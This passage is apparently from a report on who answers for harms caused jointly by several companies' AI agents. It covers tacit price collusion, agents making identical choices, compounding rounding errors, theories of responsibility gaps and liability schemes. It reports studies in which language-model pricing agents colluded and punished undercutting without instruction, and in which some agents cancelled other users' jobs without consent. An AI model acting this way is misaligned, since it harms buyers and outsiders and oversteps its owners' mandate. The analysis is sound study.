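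The companies then test their agents together, using copies that can't place real orders. They could cancel a permission in the middle of a negotiation, change a delivery date 60 times, or order a part for use in water too hot for it. They should also have two employees reconstruct an old order from the signed segments, since a log that nobody has tried to use may well be missing something. It makes sense to repeat the tests every six months and whenever either company changes its model. If the supplier can't take part, the pump maker can simulate the supplier's agent, but the result will depend heavily on the pump maker's assumptions about it.

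Reid and colleagues recommend that participants agree on a joint response to data leaks before one happens. A failed order calls for a similar plan:

- Within an hour of a report, both companies pause the agents involved and stop any automatic deletion of logs.
- The paired officers decide by phone whether to hold the goods, and tell the freight broker.
- Within two working days, the companies exchange signed segments for the order, with unrelated prices and personal data removed.
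- Within five working days, they write a single timeline and mark any points they disagree on. The presumption about missing records applies to those points.
- The agents resume only when both officers have approved the fix and the companies have repeated the test that would have caught the error.

A supplier with 12 employees may list the same person in every row of the table and have no budget for a test environment. It can still exchange phone numbers, use the task reference and require a matching acknowledgement before it cuts any brass. If it sells mostly standard fittings, it could leave special shapes out of the agents' mandates and have people handle the few orders that need a drawing.

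## Harms that no participating organization answers for

The procedures two companies set up with each other mostly catch errors that would cost one of them money. They do much less to protect people outside the deal. Even if every agent in a market stays within its mandate, the logs are complete, and the companies on both sides of every order are satisfied, the agents' combined actions can still leave outsiders worse off. Each company can then truthfully say that its own agent did nothing wrong.

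Sellers' agents may settle on high prices without agreeing to do so, or many buyers' agents may react to the same news in the same way and empty a warehouse. An inaccuracy that every company considers acceptable may also grow dangerously large as agents pass it along.

### High prices without an agreement

Suppose only two foundries make a certain fitting, and each has an AI agent that sets its price and has been told to maximize long-term profit. Over a few months, both prices rise from $2.80 to $3.20. Nobody at either foundry has discussed prices with the other, and the agents have never exchanged a message. The pump maker, which buys 6,000 fittings a month, pays $2,400 more a month and passes the cost on to the hospitals that buy its pumps. Its purchasing agent doesn't flag the increase because $3.20 is below the $3.50 ceiling.

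In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether language models would collude on prices without being told to. In each period of a simulated market, two agents set prices for competing products and then saw both prices and their own sales. The researchers instructed the agents to seek long-term profit, without suggesting cooperation or retaliation, and did not tell them that the competitor was software. The agents could communicate only through their prices. They still quickly and consistently reached prices above the competitive level. The result also held for GPT-5.2, a newer model.

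Small changes to the instructions made a large difference. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, while another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first brought profits close to what a single owner of both firms would earn. A manager could put either sentence in a mandate without thinking about competitors.

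To find out what kept prices high, the researchers reset a simulation to an earlier point and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The agents also tended to respond to a rival's low price by setting low prices themselves for several periods. In economists' theories of collusion, the threat of such retaliation makes undercutting unprofitable.

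*Sticky Collusion* (2026) repeated this market in a small pilot with GPT-6-Luna. The competitive price was $1.47, and a monopolist would have charged $1.93. In three of five markets, both agents settled on prices between $1.70 and about $2.32, which counted as collusion in the pilot. In the other two, prices stayed above the monopoly price. Replacing one or both agents with fresh copies usually ended the collusion, but only because the fresh copies opened above the monopoly price. A company that discovers collusion therefore can't count on fixing it by restarting its agent.

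More competition seems to keep prices down. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that prices rose by 22% with two patient sellers and 36% with three, but by only 11% with four and 3% with five. Prices stayed near the competitive level when a language model faced Q-learning, an older type of algorithm that learns by trial and error. But Fish and colleagues found high prices even when firms used different pricing agents, so variety alone may not protect buyers. Buyers are probably fairly safe from collusion on a standard fitting with dozens of suppliers, but not on a special part that only two foundries make.

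The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, whose pricing software predates today's AI agents. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) analysed prices at every German station from 2016 to 2018. Pricing software became widely available in 2017, but no public record showed which stations used it, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how fast it reacted to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes occurred within four weeks of each other, which happened at about 30% of stations.

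A simple comparison could mislead, because a well-managed station might be more likely both to buy the software and to earn more. To get around this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, which should not depend on the quality of one local manager. They estimated that adoption raised the average margin (the retail price minus the wholesale price) by 0.8 cents per litre, or about 9%. The effect depended on the competition in the station's postal area:

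| Stations in the area | Effect on margins |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopted | No significant change |
| Two stations, one of which adopted | No change |
| Two stations, both of which adopted | Up 3.2 cents per litre, or about 38% |

Stations without rivals didn't gain, though they should have if the software had only predicted demand better. Margins took about a year to start rising, and where two rival stations had both adopted the software, each became more likely to match the other's price cuts immediately. This pattern fits algorithms having learned that undercutting is unprofitable.

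Later versions of the study changed some of the figures but not the pattern. Clark and Ershov (2023), in a summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, estimated that about 20% of stations had adopted the software and that margins rose by about 15% on average, and by almost 40% where every station in a small market had adopted. The published paper, by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), reports that in areas with three stations, too, margins rose only if all three adopted. The main weakness is that the researchers inferred adoption from prices without seeing the software. They could not tell whether neighbouring stations used the same product, and they had no direct evidence that any company had behaved anticompetitively.

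Where both stations adopted, the average price rose by 4 cents per litre, so a driver paid about €2 more for 50 litres. Few drivers would notice this, let alone sue over it. The station owners could notice it much more easily, but they profit from the higher margins, so none of them has a reason to report it. By contrast, when a misread weight overloads a truck, at least one of the companies loses money and wants to know why.

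The law also gives the owners little reason to come forward. According to Clark and Ershov, a company that adopts pricing software on its own does not violate competition law in most jurisdictions, because authorities look for communication between competitors. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which organizations treated a lack of accountability as a strategic resource.

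### Agents that react alike

Many companies buy their agents from the same few providers, and the agents read the same public information. If a distributor announces that seals are running low, agents at dozens of companies may decide within seconds to stock up. Each order is sensible on its own, but together the orders can cause the shortage the companies wanted to avoid.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) studies a simple case of this with computing jobs. In the final round, nine agents had one job each and chose between two servers. Server A could finish six jobs and server B two, so seven agents at A and two at B would finish eight of the nine jobs. All nine agents saw the same correct record that server A was working again after being down.

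Four of the five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, sent nearly every job to server A, leaving server B idle, and finished about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured B, the smaller server, and finished 4.88 jobs on average. If each agent had instead chosen at random, with a 74% probability of picking A, they would have finished 7.40 jobs on average.

The agents could not see each other's choices, but they tended to give identical answers because they received identical text. When the researchers gave each agent a different random number, with no instructions for using it, GPT-6.1 Sol's average rose from 6.00 to 7.25 jobs and Gemini's from 5.04 to 7.25. Giving all nine agents the same number produced averages of only 5.12 and 5.50 jobs, respectively. Different numbers barely changed the choices of Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, so the remedy does not work for every model.

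A company could not have found this problem by testing its agent alone, because a single agent that chose server A would always have finished its job. The harm from identical choices also depends on capacity. With six jobs instead of nine, sending them all to A lost nothing.

When people share a resource, each can have their own agent, or a single agent can serve everyone. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared these two arrangements using five models and 77 scenarios. In one set of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, programmers competed to get their changes into a release before a deadline. In a third, a clinic was full, so booking an urgent patient meant moving someone else's appointment.

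The table shows results for two Claude models when the separate agents could message each other. The first two rows give the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible. The clinic row covers cases where the relevant facts arrived over several calls, and gives the percentage in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
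|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |

In a fourth set of scenarios, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. The single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

The separate agents failed for different reasons. As the groups sharing a computing budget grew from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. At the clinic, many agents had the facts they needed but did not act on them. Clear instructions raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%.

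These results apply only indirectly to companies that trade. The users shared a laboratory, a code base or a clinic, so someone could have put one agent in charge of the whole resource. Competing foundries can't do that, because a single agent setting both their prices would amount to a cartel. Any way of stopping agents from crowding the same resource has to leave companies free to compete.

Similar reactions can quickly destabilize prices in financial markets. On May 6, 2010, major American share indexes fell by 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. According to a joint report by two American regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, a fund's program sold futures without regard to price. Some other firms' programs then sold as well, and others stopped trading. These programs were much simpler than AI agents, but each firm was taking an ordinary precaution by selling or withdrawing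 in a falling market.

### Errors that grow between companies

When the document firm's agent changed a lead content of 2.5% to 0.25%, an investigator could trace the error to that firm. Responsibility is harder to assign when every company's contribution is acceptable on its own.

Suppose a seal can withstand a pressure of 10.0 bar. Its maker, a wholesaler, the pump maker and an installer each use an agent to convert the figure and pass it on, and each agent's instructions let it round by up to 2%. The figure becomes 10.2, then 10.4, 10.6 and finally 10.8. A hospital runs the pump at 10.7 bar, the seal bursts, and the water damages a ward. The final figure was 8% too high, even though every agent followed its instructions. The hospital may have a claim against whoever sold it the pump.

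Little evidence exists on how often errors grow across several companies. Paliskara and colleagues measured a related problem, how often information gets lost between two agents. When personal assistants placed a group order, another agent had sent the user's request to the agent placing the order in 94 to 99% of cases, but the request was in the text that agent was working from in time in only 47 to 67%. Agents also made unsupported claims about people in more than half of the runs with Claude models, though the researchers did not establish that these claims caused the failures.

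### Many hands and responsibility voids

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in 1980, writing about decisions that involve many government officials. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. Nguyen and colleagues recount that she identified three other barriers to accountability. People treat harm as an unavoidable bug, shift the blame to a convenient target, or claim ownership of software while refusing liability for it.

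Better records can often solve the problem of many hands, because they may show that one of the parties did something wrong. A responsibility void is more serious because no member of the group whose conduct caused the harm meets the conditions for being responsible for it, so even a complete record would not identify anyone responsible. Whether a void exists depends heavily on those conditions.

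Suppose a distributor has 100 seal kits for repairing hospital pumps. Six repair firms need 15 kits each, or 90 in total, but each firm has authorized its agent to order up to 25 when stock is low. The distributor announces that stock is low, and all six agents order 25, for a total of 150. The distributor fills the orders as they arrive. Four firms get 25 kits each and two get none, so 30 pumps stay broken.

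Under the usual legal test of causation, a defendant's act causes a harm if the harm would not have happened "but for" that act. If any one of the firms had not ordered, the other five orders would still have totaled 125 kits, and there would still have been a shortage. No firm is therefore a but-for cause of the shortage, and if responsibility requires but-for causation, no firm is responsible for it.

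Under another test, developed by the legal scholar Richard Wright, an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm (NESS). Four orders total exactly 100, the available stock, so it takes five to cause a shortage. Each firm belongs to a set of five whose orders would not exceed the stock without its own. All six firms are therefore causes, so this test leaves no void.

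The but-for test also gives a different answer if the question is about the size of the shortage:

| Test | Result for each firm | Who is a cause |
|---|---|---|
| But-for: would there have been no shortage? | No, because 125 kits still exceed 100 | Nobody |
| But-for: would the shortage have been smaller? | Yes, 25 kits instead of 50 | All six |
| NESS: is the order needed in a set that exceeds the stock? | Yes, in a set of five | All six |

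Neither test that removes the void determines how to divide the harm. If each firm answers for the 25 kits it added to the shortage, the total is 150, three times the actual shortage. The NESS test does not distinguish between large and small orders. If a seventh firm had ordered a single kit, it would also count as a cause, because that kit and four orders of 25 come to 101.

A firm can also be a cause of the shortage without being at fault for it. The six firms ordered more than they needed, which may be a reason to blame them. But if each had needed 25 kits, all six would still be causes under the same test, even though they could not have prevented the shortage by ordering only what they needed.

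### Gaps and diffusion when agents act in turn

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses a stricter test than either of these. Under this test, an agent is responsible for a harm only if it could have taken an action guaranteed to prevent the harm, whatever the others did. There is a responsibility gap, or void, if no agent had such an action, and diffusion of responsibility if several did, in which case each can blame the others.

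In one example, fish in a river die only if two factories both pollute it. Either factory could have saved the fish by not polluting, so both are responsible, a case of diffused responsibility. In another example, a prisoner escapes execution only if a clemency board and the governor both support the petition. If both refuse and the prisoner later turns out to be innocent, neither is responsible, because neither alone could have guaranteed the prisoner's survival.

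A group can sometimes close a gap by acting in turn, so that the last member sees what the others have done and can prevent the harm. This doesn't help the prisoner, because if the board decides first and refuses, the governor can no longer save him, and the board could not have saved him alone.

The repair firms have the same problem. Suppose each agent orders either 25 kits or none. With five firms, any one of them could guarantee that there was no shortage by not ordering, since the other four could order at most 100. If all five order, all five are responsible. With a sixth firm, no single firm can guarantee this, because the other five could still order 125. No firm is then responsible, whatever the sequence in which they act.

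So far the distributor has only filled orders. If it can also limit each firm to 16 kits, it can guarantee that every firm gets the 15 it needs, and under the test it is responsible for failing to do so. So whether there is a gap can depend on which participants the analysis includes.

Jiang and Naumov summarize earlier results that also connect the absence of gaps with one participant's power over the outcome. Braham and van Hees proved that when group members rank options simultaneously, any procedure without gaps must be a dictatorship, unless different members are responsible for different aspects of the outcome. Duijf and Van De Putte worked out which procedures in this setting have no gaps. Naumov and Tao found that when a decision takes several steps and everyone has full information, there are no gaps exactly when one member can at some point settle the outcome either way, although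 it need not always be the same member. In a market, a dictator would be one company that decides what everyone buys, and that much control is a serious drawback even if it makes clear whom to blame. A distributor that can limit orders of one product has much less power.

Jiang and Naumov's main results concern how hard it is to check a set of rules in advance. They describe the rules by a logical formula and let each agent act once, in a fixed order. Checking that the rules never produce diffusion is Π₂-complete, and checking that they never leave a gap is Π₃-complete. Computer scientists expect no efficient general method for either problem. Checking for both at once is only Π₂-complete, which surprised the researchers. For six firms with two choices each, a computer can try all 64 combinations. A hundred firms have more than 10³⁰ combinations, so a marketplace operator would have to rely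 on rules with a simpler structure, such as a limit per customer.

Companies should not apply this test to the software itself. Jiang and Naumov suggest in a footnote that responsibility for an artificial agent's actions should, at present, probably pass to its owners and manufacturers. An owner may have had options that its agent lacked, such as giving the agent a smaller mandate or phoning the distributor.

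### The Accountability Horizon theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) argue in *The Accountability Horizon* that above a certain level of autonomy, no way of dividing responsibility among individuals can work. (Cobbe and colleagues use "accountability horizon" differently, in describing supply chains.) Their theorem applies to people and AI agents who influence each other in a loop. For example, a trader adjusts one agent's limits, that agent's trades affect a second agent, and the second agent's results lead the trader to adjust the limits again.

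Tibebu and Shemtaga set four conditions for a legitimate division of responsibility:

- A participant bears responsibility only for outcomes on which its actions had a causal effect.
- Its share is no greater than the probability it could have assigned to the outcome when it acted.
- At least one participant bears more than a trivial share.
- The shares add up to 100%.

One measure of an AI agent's autonomy is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is how often the agent does things its human supervisor would not approve of, and the second is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. An agent that scores 0.9 and 0.8 has an autonomy of 0.72.

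Let *A* be the lowest autonomy of any AI agent in the loop, and *n* the number of participants, human or artificial. The key step in the proof is that nobody in the loop can foresee certain joint outcomes with a probability above 1 − *A*. By the second condition, nobody's share can exceed 1 − *A* either, so the shares add up to at most *n*(1 − *A*). This is less than 100% whenever *A* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, which is two thirds for a loop of three.

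In the trading example, the smallest loop has three members and *A* is 0.621. Each member's share of the responsibility can be at most 1 − *A*, or 37.9%, so the three shares can add up to about 114%, and a full division is just possible. If *A* rises to 0.70, the shares can add up to only 90%, and at least 10% of the responsibility belongs to nobody. Audits and better logs help only if they make the agents more predictable, which would lower *A*.

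The theorem is a rather poor fit for companies that trade with each other. It requires a person in the loop, but the pump maker's and the supplier's agents may exchange messages all weekend before anyone reads them. A manager who revises a mandate every month does create a loop, though a slow one. The proof also assumes that the participants' reactions to each other settle down, which excludes a runaway fall in prices.

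The theorem does not cover the six repair firms because they form no loop, but they would still fail its conditions. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite the NESS test in support of their first condition, but their formula measures whether one participant's action changes the probability of the outcome. If the other five firms are certain to order, no single order changes the probability of a shortage. Under that formula, nobody can then bear any responsibility, even though the case does not involve high autonomy.

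The limit based on foresight is even harder to accept. A drunk driver may have only a 1% chance of killing someone on the way home, but if it happens, hardly anyone would say the driver bears at most 1% of the responsibility. People can be fully responsible for an unlikely result if they knowingly took an unreasonable risk, and a company that deploys an agent it can't predict may be in a similar position.

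The theorem also divides responsibility among individual people and AI agents, while most contracts and courts deal with organizations. A company can be responsible for what its software did even if no employee foresaw it, as Air Canada was. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the impossibility disappears if responsibility requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome. Their simulations of 3,000 random groups confirm that the model behaves as the theorem predicts, but don't test whether real organizations resemble the model.

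A score below the threshold does not assure a company that responsibility can be fully divided among the participants either. The proof that it can be assumes that their foresight adds up to at least 100%. The theorem limits how much they can foresee, but it does not guarantee that they foresee that much. It is more useful for showing that individual shares of responsibility can fall short of the whole when nobody can foresee the joint result, which is a reason to hold organizations responsible as well as the people and agents within them.

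### Whether there is a gap at all

Some philosophers think the gap is not a real problem. Tibebu and Shemtaga mention Königs, who questioned whether responsibility gaps are troubling, and Tigard's paper *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. One argument is that a company that lets an agent act without approval has accepted responsibility for bad outcomes, because it knows it can't predict everything the agent will do and it takes the profit when things go well.

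This argument is convincing when one company's agent causes the harm. The pump maker is still responsible for a surplus order that nobody expected, because unexpected orders are an obvious risk of using a purchasing agent. The argument also works fairly well for the pressure figure. Each company chose to let software round a safety limit without checking the original, and any engineer could have told them that small errors add up.

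The argument is weaker for the repair firms, because each agent did what its owner wanted. For the argument to apply, the firms would have to have accepted the risk that other firms' agents would do the same thing at the same time. A firm that had never seen this happen could reasonably say that it did not know about the risk. That claim would be hard to defend after a second shortage, or if the firm knew that its competitors used the same model and reorder rule.

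It is strange to say that the petrol stations "accept the risk" of high prices. People who accept a risk normally agree to bear the loss themselves, but here the stations gain and the drivers lose, and the stations can't accept that loss on the drivers' behalf. Their choice to use the software may be a good reason to hold them responsible for its effects, but it doesn't make them answer to anyone. Drivers would still need someone with access to the prices, and ideally to the software, to find out what happened and demand an explanation.

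## Ways to make someone answer for shared harms

An outsider harmed by several companies' agents has to rely on the general law, because the companies' contracts with each other usually give outsiders no rights. The law determines when a company has to pay and how the companies share what they owe. To be compensated, the outsider also needs at least one of them to have the money to pay.

Suppose agents again round up a seal's pressure limit as they pass it on, this time at three companies: a wholesaler, the pump maker and an installer. The limit starts at 10.0 bar and each agent adds about 3%, so a hospital that needs 10.7 bar sees 10.9 and accepts the pump. The seal bursts, and the water destroys $900,000 of equipment in a private laboratory downstairs. The three companies contributed equally, because if any one of them had passed the figure on unchanged, the hospital would have seen 10.6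 and ordered a stronger pump. By the time the laboratory sues, the wholesaler is bankrupt and has no assets left.

### Fault or strict liability

Under negligence, the default rule in most legal systems, the laboratory has to show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. A company that tests its agent and keeps it within sensible limits pays nothing, which is a good reason to do both. Herbosch's *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), an economic analysis of tort law, notes the familiar weakness that once a company has met the standard of care, it has no reason to use its agent less often, because victims bear any remaining harm.

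The laboratory also gets nothing if each company was reasonably careful. The companies might argue that 3% is a small error, but a court could answer that any engineer knows not to round a safety limit up, whatever the next company does with the figure. The six repair firms that each ordered 25 seal kits have a better defence, at least the first time it happens.

In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo says American courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Claimants would have to prove carelessness while the industry is still working out what reasonable precautions are. Anat Lior, another law professor, says a court can sometimes infer fault without looking inside the system, such as when an autonomous vehicle runs a red light. This is harder with three companies, because a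 court could infer from a burst seal that somebody made a mistake, but not which company made it.

Strict liability would make each deploying organization pay for harm its agent causes, even if the organization was careful. The laboratory could not protect itself from a pump it knew nothing about, so leaving the loss with the laboratory makes no one safer. But the companies can decide how carefully and how often to use their agents. Herbosch makes this argument for victims who never chose to deal with an AI system, but wants strict liability mainly for developers. For deploying organizations, Herbosch prefers a duty of care that gets stricter the more they know about the agent. This duty comes close to strict liability when the agent is simple and the developer has explained its limitations.

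The main objection to strict liability for deploying organizations is that a small installer can neither predict nor fix the errors of a ready-made agent, and might give up a tool that prevents more accidents than it causes. In theory the installer can recover the cost from its provider, but the large model providers' standard terms would usually limit it to a year's fees. Strict liability therefore works well only if the law also gives deploying organizations a claim against the provider that those terms can't remove.

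It makes most sense for injuries and damaged property. A single order can cause purely financial losses for many parties, from the hospital that lacks a pump to the surgeon who loses a day's fees, so a company could never estimate what it might owe. Negligence seems the better rule for these losses, although courts often restrict negligence claims for them too.

### Who bears the share of a bankrupt company

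Suppose a court holds all three companies liable for the flood. If each owes only its own equal share, the laboratory collects $300,000 each from the pump maker and the installer, and nothing from the third company, which is insolvent. Each company can estimate what its own mistakes will cost and never pays for another's. But the laboratory bears a $300,000 loss, as much as each solvent company, even though it made no mistake.

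Joint and several liability lets the laboratory collect the full $900,000 from either solvent company. If the pump maker pays, it can recover half, or $450,000, from the installer, assuming the court splits the wholesaler's share equally between them.

Companies object that this rule can leave a rich company with a minor role paying for everyone. If the installer also went bankrupt, the pump maker would have to pay all $900,000. However, somebody has to bear the missing share, and the pump maker could at least have asked its wholesaler for proof of insurance. This reply works for a chain of companies that chose each other, but it is much weaker for the six repair firms, which never dealt with one another and may not have known who else was ordering.

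Some legislatures have compromised between joint and proportional liability. California keeps joint liability for economic losses such as medical bills and repairs, but makes each defendant pay only its own share for pain and suffering. Some other American states apply joint liability only to a defendant that bears more than half of the fault. With three equal shares, no company is jointly liable, so the laboratory again recovers only $600,000. A rule that protects minor participants can therefore leave nobody jointly liable when many companies each contribute a little.

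Courts can also divide liability according to how much each party sold. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women had developed cancer because their mothers took a drug during pregnancy, and they could not prove which manufacturer had made the pills. The Supreme Court of California let them claim damages from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share, unless that manufacturer could show that it had not made the pills.

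This approach suits the seal kit shortage better than the flood. Suppose the shortage costs hospitals $900,000, and the seventh firm, which ordered one of the 151 kits, counts as a cause under the NESS test. That firm would pay about $128,600 if all seven split the cost equally, but about $6,000 if each paid in proportion to its order.

The drawback is that volume is a poor measure of fault. A large firm that ordered exactly what it needed would pay more than a small one that hoarded. A court could start with volume and reduce a firm's share if the firm proves that its agent had a sensible limit, much as *Sindell* let manufacturers prove their innocence.

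Shares based on benefit have a similar appeal, since those who profit from a risk should pay for it. If the wholesaler made $200 on the pump, the pump maker $1,200 and the installer $600, they would owe $90,000, $540,000 and $270,000. With the wholesaler bankrupt, the laboratory would recover $810,000. If the pump maker had gone bankrupt instead, the laboratory would recover only $360,000. Companies can also move profits between accounts much more easily than they can hide how many kits they ordered. Benefit is most useful as a basis for shares when the gain is itself the harm, as with higher margins on petrol.

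### Duties on the platform operator

If the companies' agents met on a marketplace, the outsider might want to seek compensation from the marketplace's operator. The operator may be the only party that can see all six orders for seal kits as they arrive. It can limit each customer to 16 kits, suspend an agent that behaves strangely, or refuse agents whose owners have no insurance.

Operators may also have a strong legal right to keep agents out. Competition Policy International's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), which summarizes a law firm's analysis, describes a March 2026 federal court injunction against Perplexity's shopping agent. The agent logged into Amazon accounts at the account holders' request, but the court found that it also needed Amazon's permission. The case is on appeal. If the ruling stands, an operator that excludes agents to protect its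 own business will find it harder to argue that it can't do so to protect others.

A broad duty would have serious drawbacks, though. An operator required to prevent every harm would probably admit only large, well-known companies and would gain a lot of control over how its users trade. If the duty depended on what the operator knew, it might also monitor less. A short list of specific duties avoids much of this: verifying who owns each agent, keeping the messages, limiting orders when goods are scarce, and pausing trading when prices or volumes go far outside their usual range.

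The European Union's new law on defective products, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), offers a useful model. When an injured person can't find a liable company in the EU, each distributor has a month to identify either one or its own supplier. A distributor that does neither must pay as if it were liable itself. The rule also covers some online marketplaces that sell to consumers, mainly those that make a product appear to come from the marketplace. A similar rule for business marketplaces would give operators a strong reason to exclude agents that no one takes responsibility for. But it would not help the laboratory, which knows who the wholesaler is and still can't collect from it.

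### Insurance and a common fund

Compulsory insurance covers a company's share of the damages when the company is bankrupt. If every company that used an agent for safety information had to carry $500,000 of cover, the wholesaler's insurer would pay the $300,000 the wholesaler owes. Insurers can also charge careless companies more and refuse those that keep no logs.

This insurance is difficult to price because insurers have decades of data on car accidents but very little on losses that several companies' agents cause together. A single bad model update could also produce thousands of claims at once. If insurers respond with high prices or broad exclusions, small companies may be unable to use agents. A government could begin by requiring low minimum cover for a few risky uses, make insurers share data on claims, and take on part of the risk of a very large shared failure, as some governments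 do for terrorism.

A common fund would pay what the outsider can't collect from anyone else. If 3,000 companies contributed equally, the wholesaler's share would cost each of them $100. The European Union directive lets member states use existing compensation schemes or set up new ones, preferably without public money, when nobody is liable or the liable companies are insolvent.

The table assumes that a court has found all three companies liable. If a company has insurance, its insurer would pay some or all of that company's share.

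| Scheme | Laboratory recovers | Pump maker pays | Installer pays | Others pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal separate shares | $600,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 | – |
| Joint and several liability | $900,000 | $450,000 | $450,000 | – |
| Separate shares based on profit | $810,000 | $540,000 | $270,000 | – |
| Equal shares, compulsory insurance | $900,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 (wholesaler's insurer) |
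| Equal shares, common fund | $900,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 (all contributors) |

A fund can also pay when no company was at fault, which none of the rules for dividing liability can do. But because payment doesn't depend on fault, a fund can let everyone off too easily. Careful companies pay for careless ones, and the laboratory gets its money without anybody having to explain the burst seal. The fund could reduce this problem by investigating large claims, publishing its findings, and recovering its money from companies that were at fault.

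### Agents that hold their own assets

An ordinary agent has no money to pay for harm it causes, but an agent with its own money could pay. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating legal personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate. A society could then let people sue an agent and seize its assets without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious.

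Leibo and colleagues' main case is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, the victim has nobody to sue. They compare this with maritime law, where a claimant can sue a ship itself. If the owners don't come forward to defend it and pay, a court can sell the ship or its cargo. A court could similarly seize an agent's operating capital or "arrest" its software.

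Companies with traceable owners could use such agents to avoid liability. Suppose the wholesaler's agent was a legal person with $40,000 in its account, and the wholesaler was solvent after all. If only the agent owed the wholesaler's share, the laboratory would recover $640,000 under separate shares, and the wholesaler would keep its other assets. A ship is also usually valuable and can be in only one port at a time, whereas an agent can move its money in seconds, and its software may be worthless to anyone else.

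A legislature could address this by requiring minimum capital or insurance, and by keeping any known owner liable alongside the agent. With those requirements, the proposal adds little in the ordinary case, where a company can already register a subsidiary to own its agent. Herbosch also notes that an artificial person would often need a human to represent it, which makes the idea less attractive. The proposal might still help with agents whose owners are dead or unidentifiable, but even then companies would be better off refusing to trade with an agent that has no registered owner.

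### What each scheme does to care and record-keeping

The schemes differ in what they encourage companies to do before anything goes wrong. These differences are predicted from economic reasoning, not measured in companies that use agents.

| Scheme | Reasons to take care | Reasons to keep records |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Meet the standard, but no reason to use agents less | Logs can prove care, but also carelessness |
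| Strict liability | Use agents more safely, and less where the risk is high | To claim money back from a provider |
| Separate shares | Fix one's own agent, but ignore partners' agents | To show that others contributed more |
| Joint and several liability | Check partners' agents and finances too | To recover the others' shares |
| Shares by volume | Order less, but not necessarily more carefully | Mainly to prove quantities |
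| Platform duties | The operator sets limits and watches for unusual patterns | The operator has to show that it did so |
| Compulsory insurance | Depends on whether premiums reflect risk | Strong if the policy requires logs |
| Common fund | Weak, unless levies reflect risk | Weak, unless the fund investigates |
| Agents as legal persons | Weak if the owner risks only the agent's account | Weak for the same reason |

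Joint liability has the advantage of giving the pump maker a reason to test how the two agents work together and to insist on records it can combine with its own, because it may have to pay the wholesaler's share. If each company is liable only for its own share, the pump maker benefits when the wholesaler's part in the accident looks as large as possible.

Negligence liability can discourage record-keeping, because a company that suspects its agent rounds badly may prefer not to have proof. Herbosch suggests treating logging as part of the duty of care, so that a company without logs would struggle to show it had been diligent. Shifting the burden of proof to the companies would have a similar effect.

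Under the EU directive, a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. But this covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". On that wording, a company that deletes its log is less likely to face the presumption than one that keeps the log and refuses to hand it over. Another presumption partly closes this gap for claimants who face excessive technical difficulty and can show that a defect is likely, but requiring companies to keep logs would be simpler.

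### The law in December 2026

The EU's new product rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. They treat software as a product. A court must consider how a product's ability to learn affects its safety, and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. When several companies are liable for the same damage, their liability is joint and several. Neither a contract nor a third party's contribution to the accident reduces what they owe the victim.

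Yet the laboratory would get nothing under these rules, because only natural persons can claim and the European Union excludes "property used exclusively for professional purposes". A technician could claim if the water had injured them or ruined a laptop they also used at home. They might not have to mention AI, because a pump with the wrong pressure limit in its instructions may itself be a defective product. Drivers who overpaid for petrol have no claim, since the directive covers injury, damaged property and lost personal data but not high prices.

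The directive also applies to manufacturers, importers and others who supply a product, but generally not to companies that only use one. A company counts as a manufacturer, though, if it builds an agent for its own use, or if it substantially modifies someone else's agent outside the original maker's control and puts it into service. The pump maker's status as a manufacturer could depend on whether it retrained a standard agent or only wrote a mandate for it.

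A second EU law, the proposed AI Liability Directive, would have covered claims based on fault. It would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and presume causation under certain conditions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The Commission thought that governments were unlikely to agree on it. It announced the withdrawal in its 2025 work programme and completed it in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page. Baker McKenzie concludes that each country's own law generally governs fault-based claims. The laboratory would therefore face different rules on proof in Lyon and in Munich.

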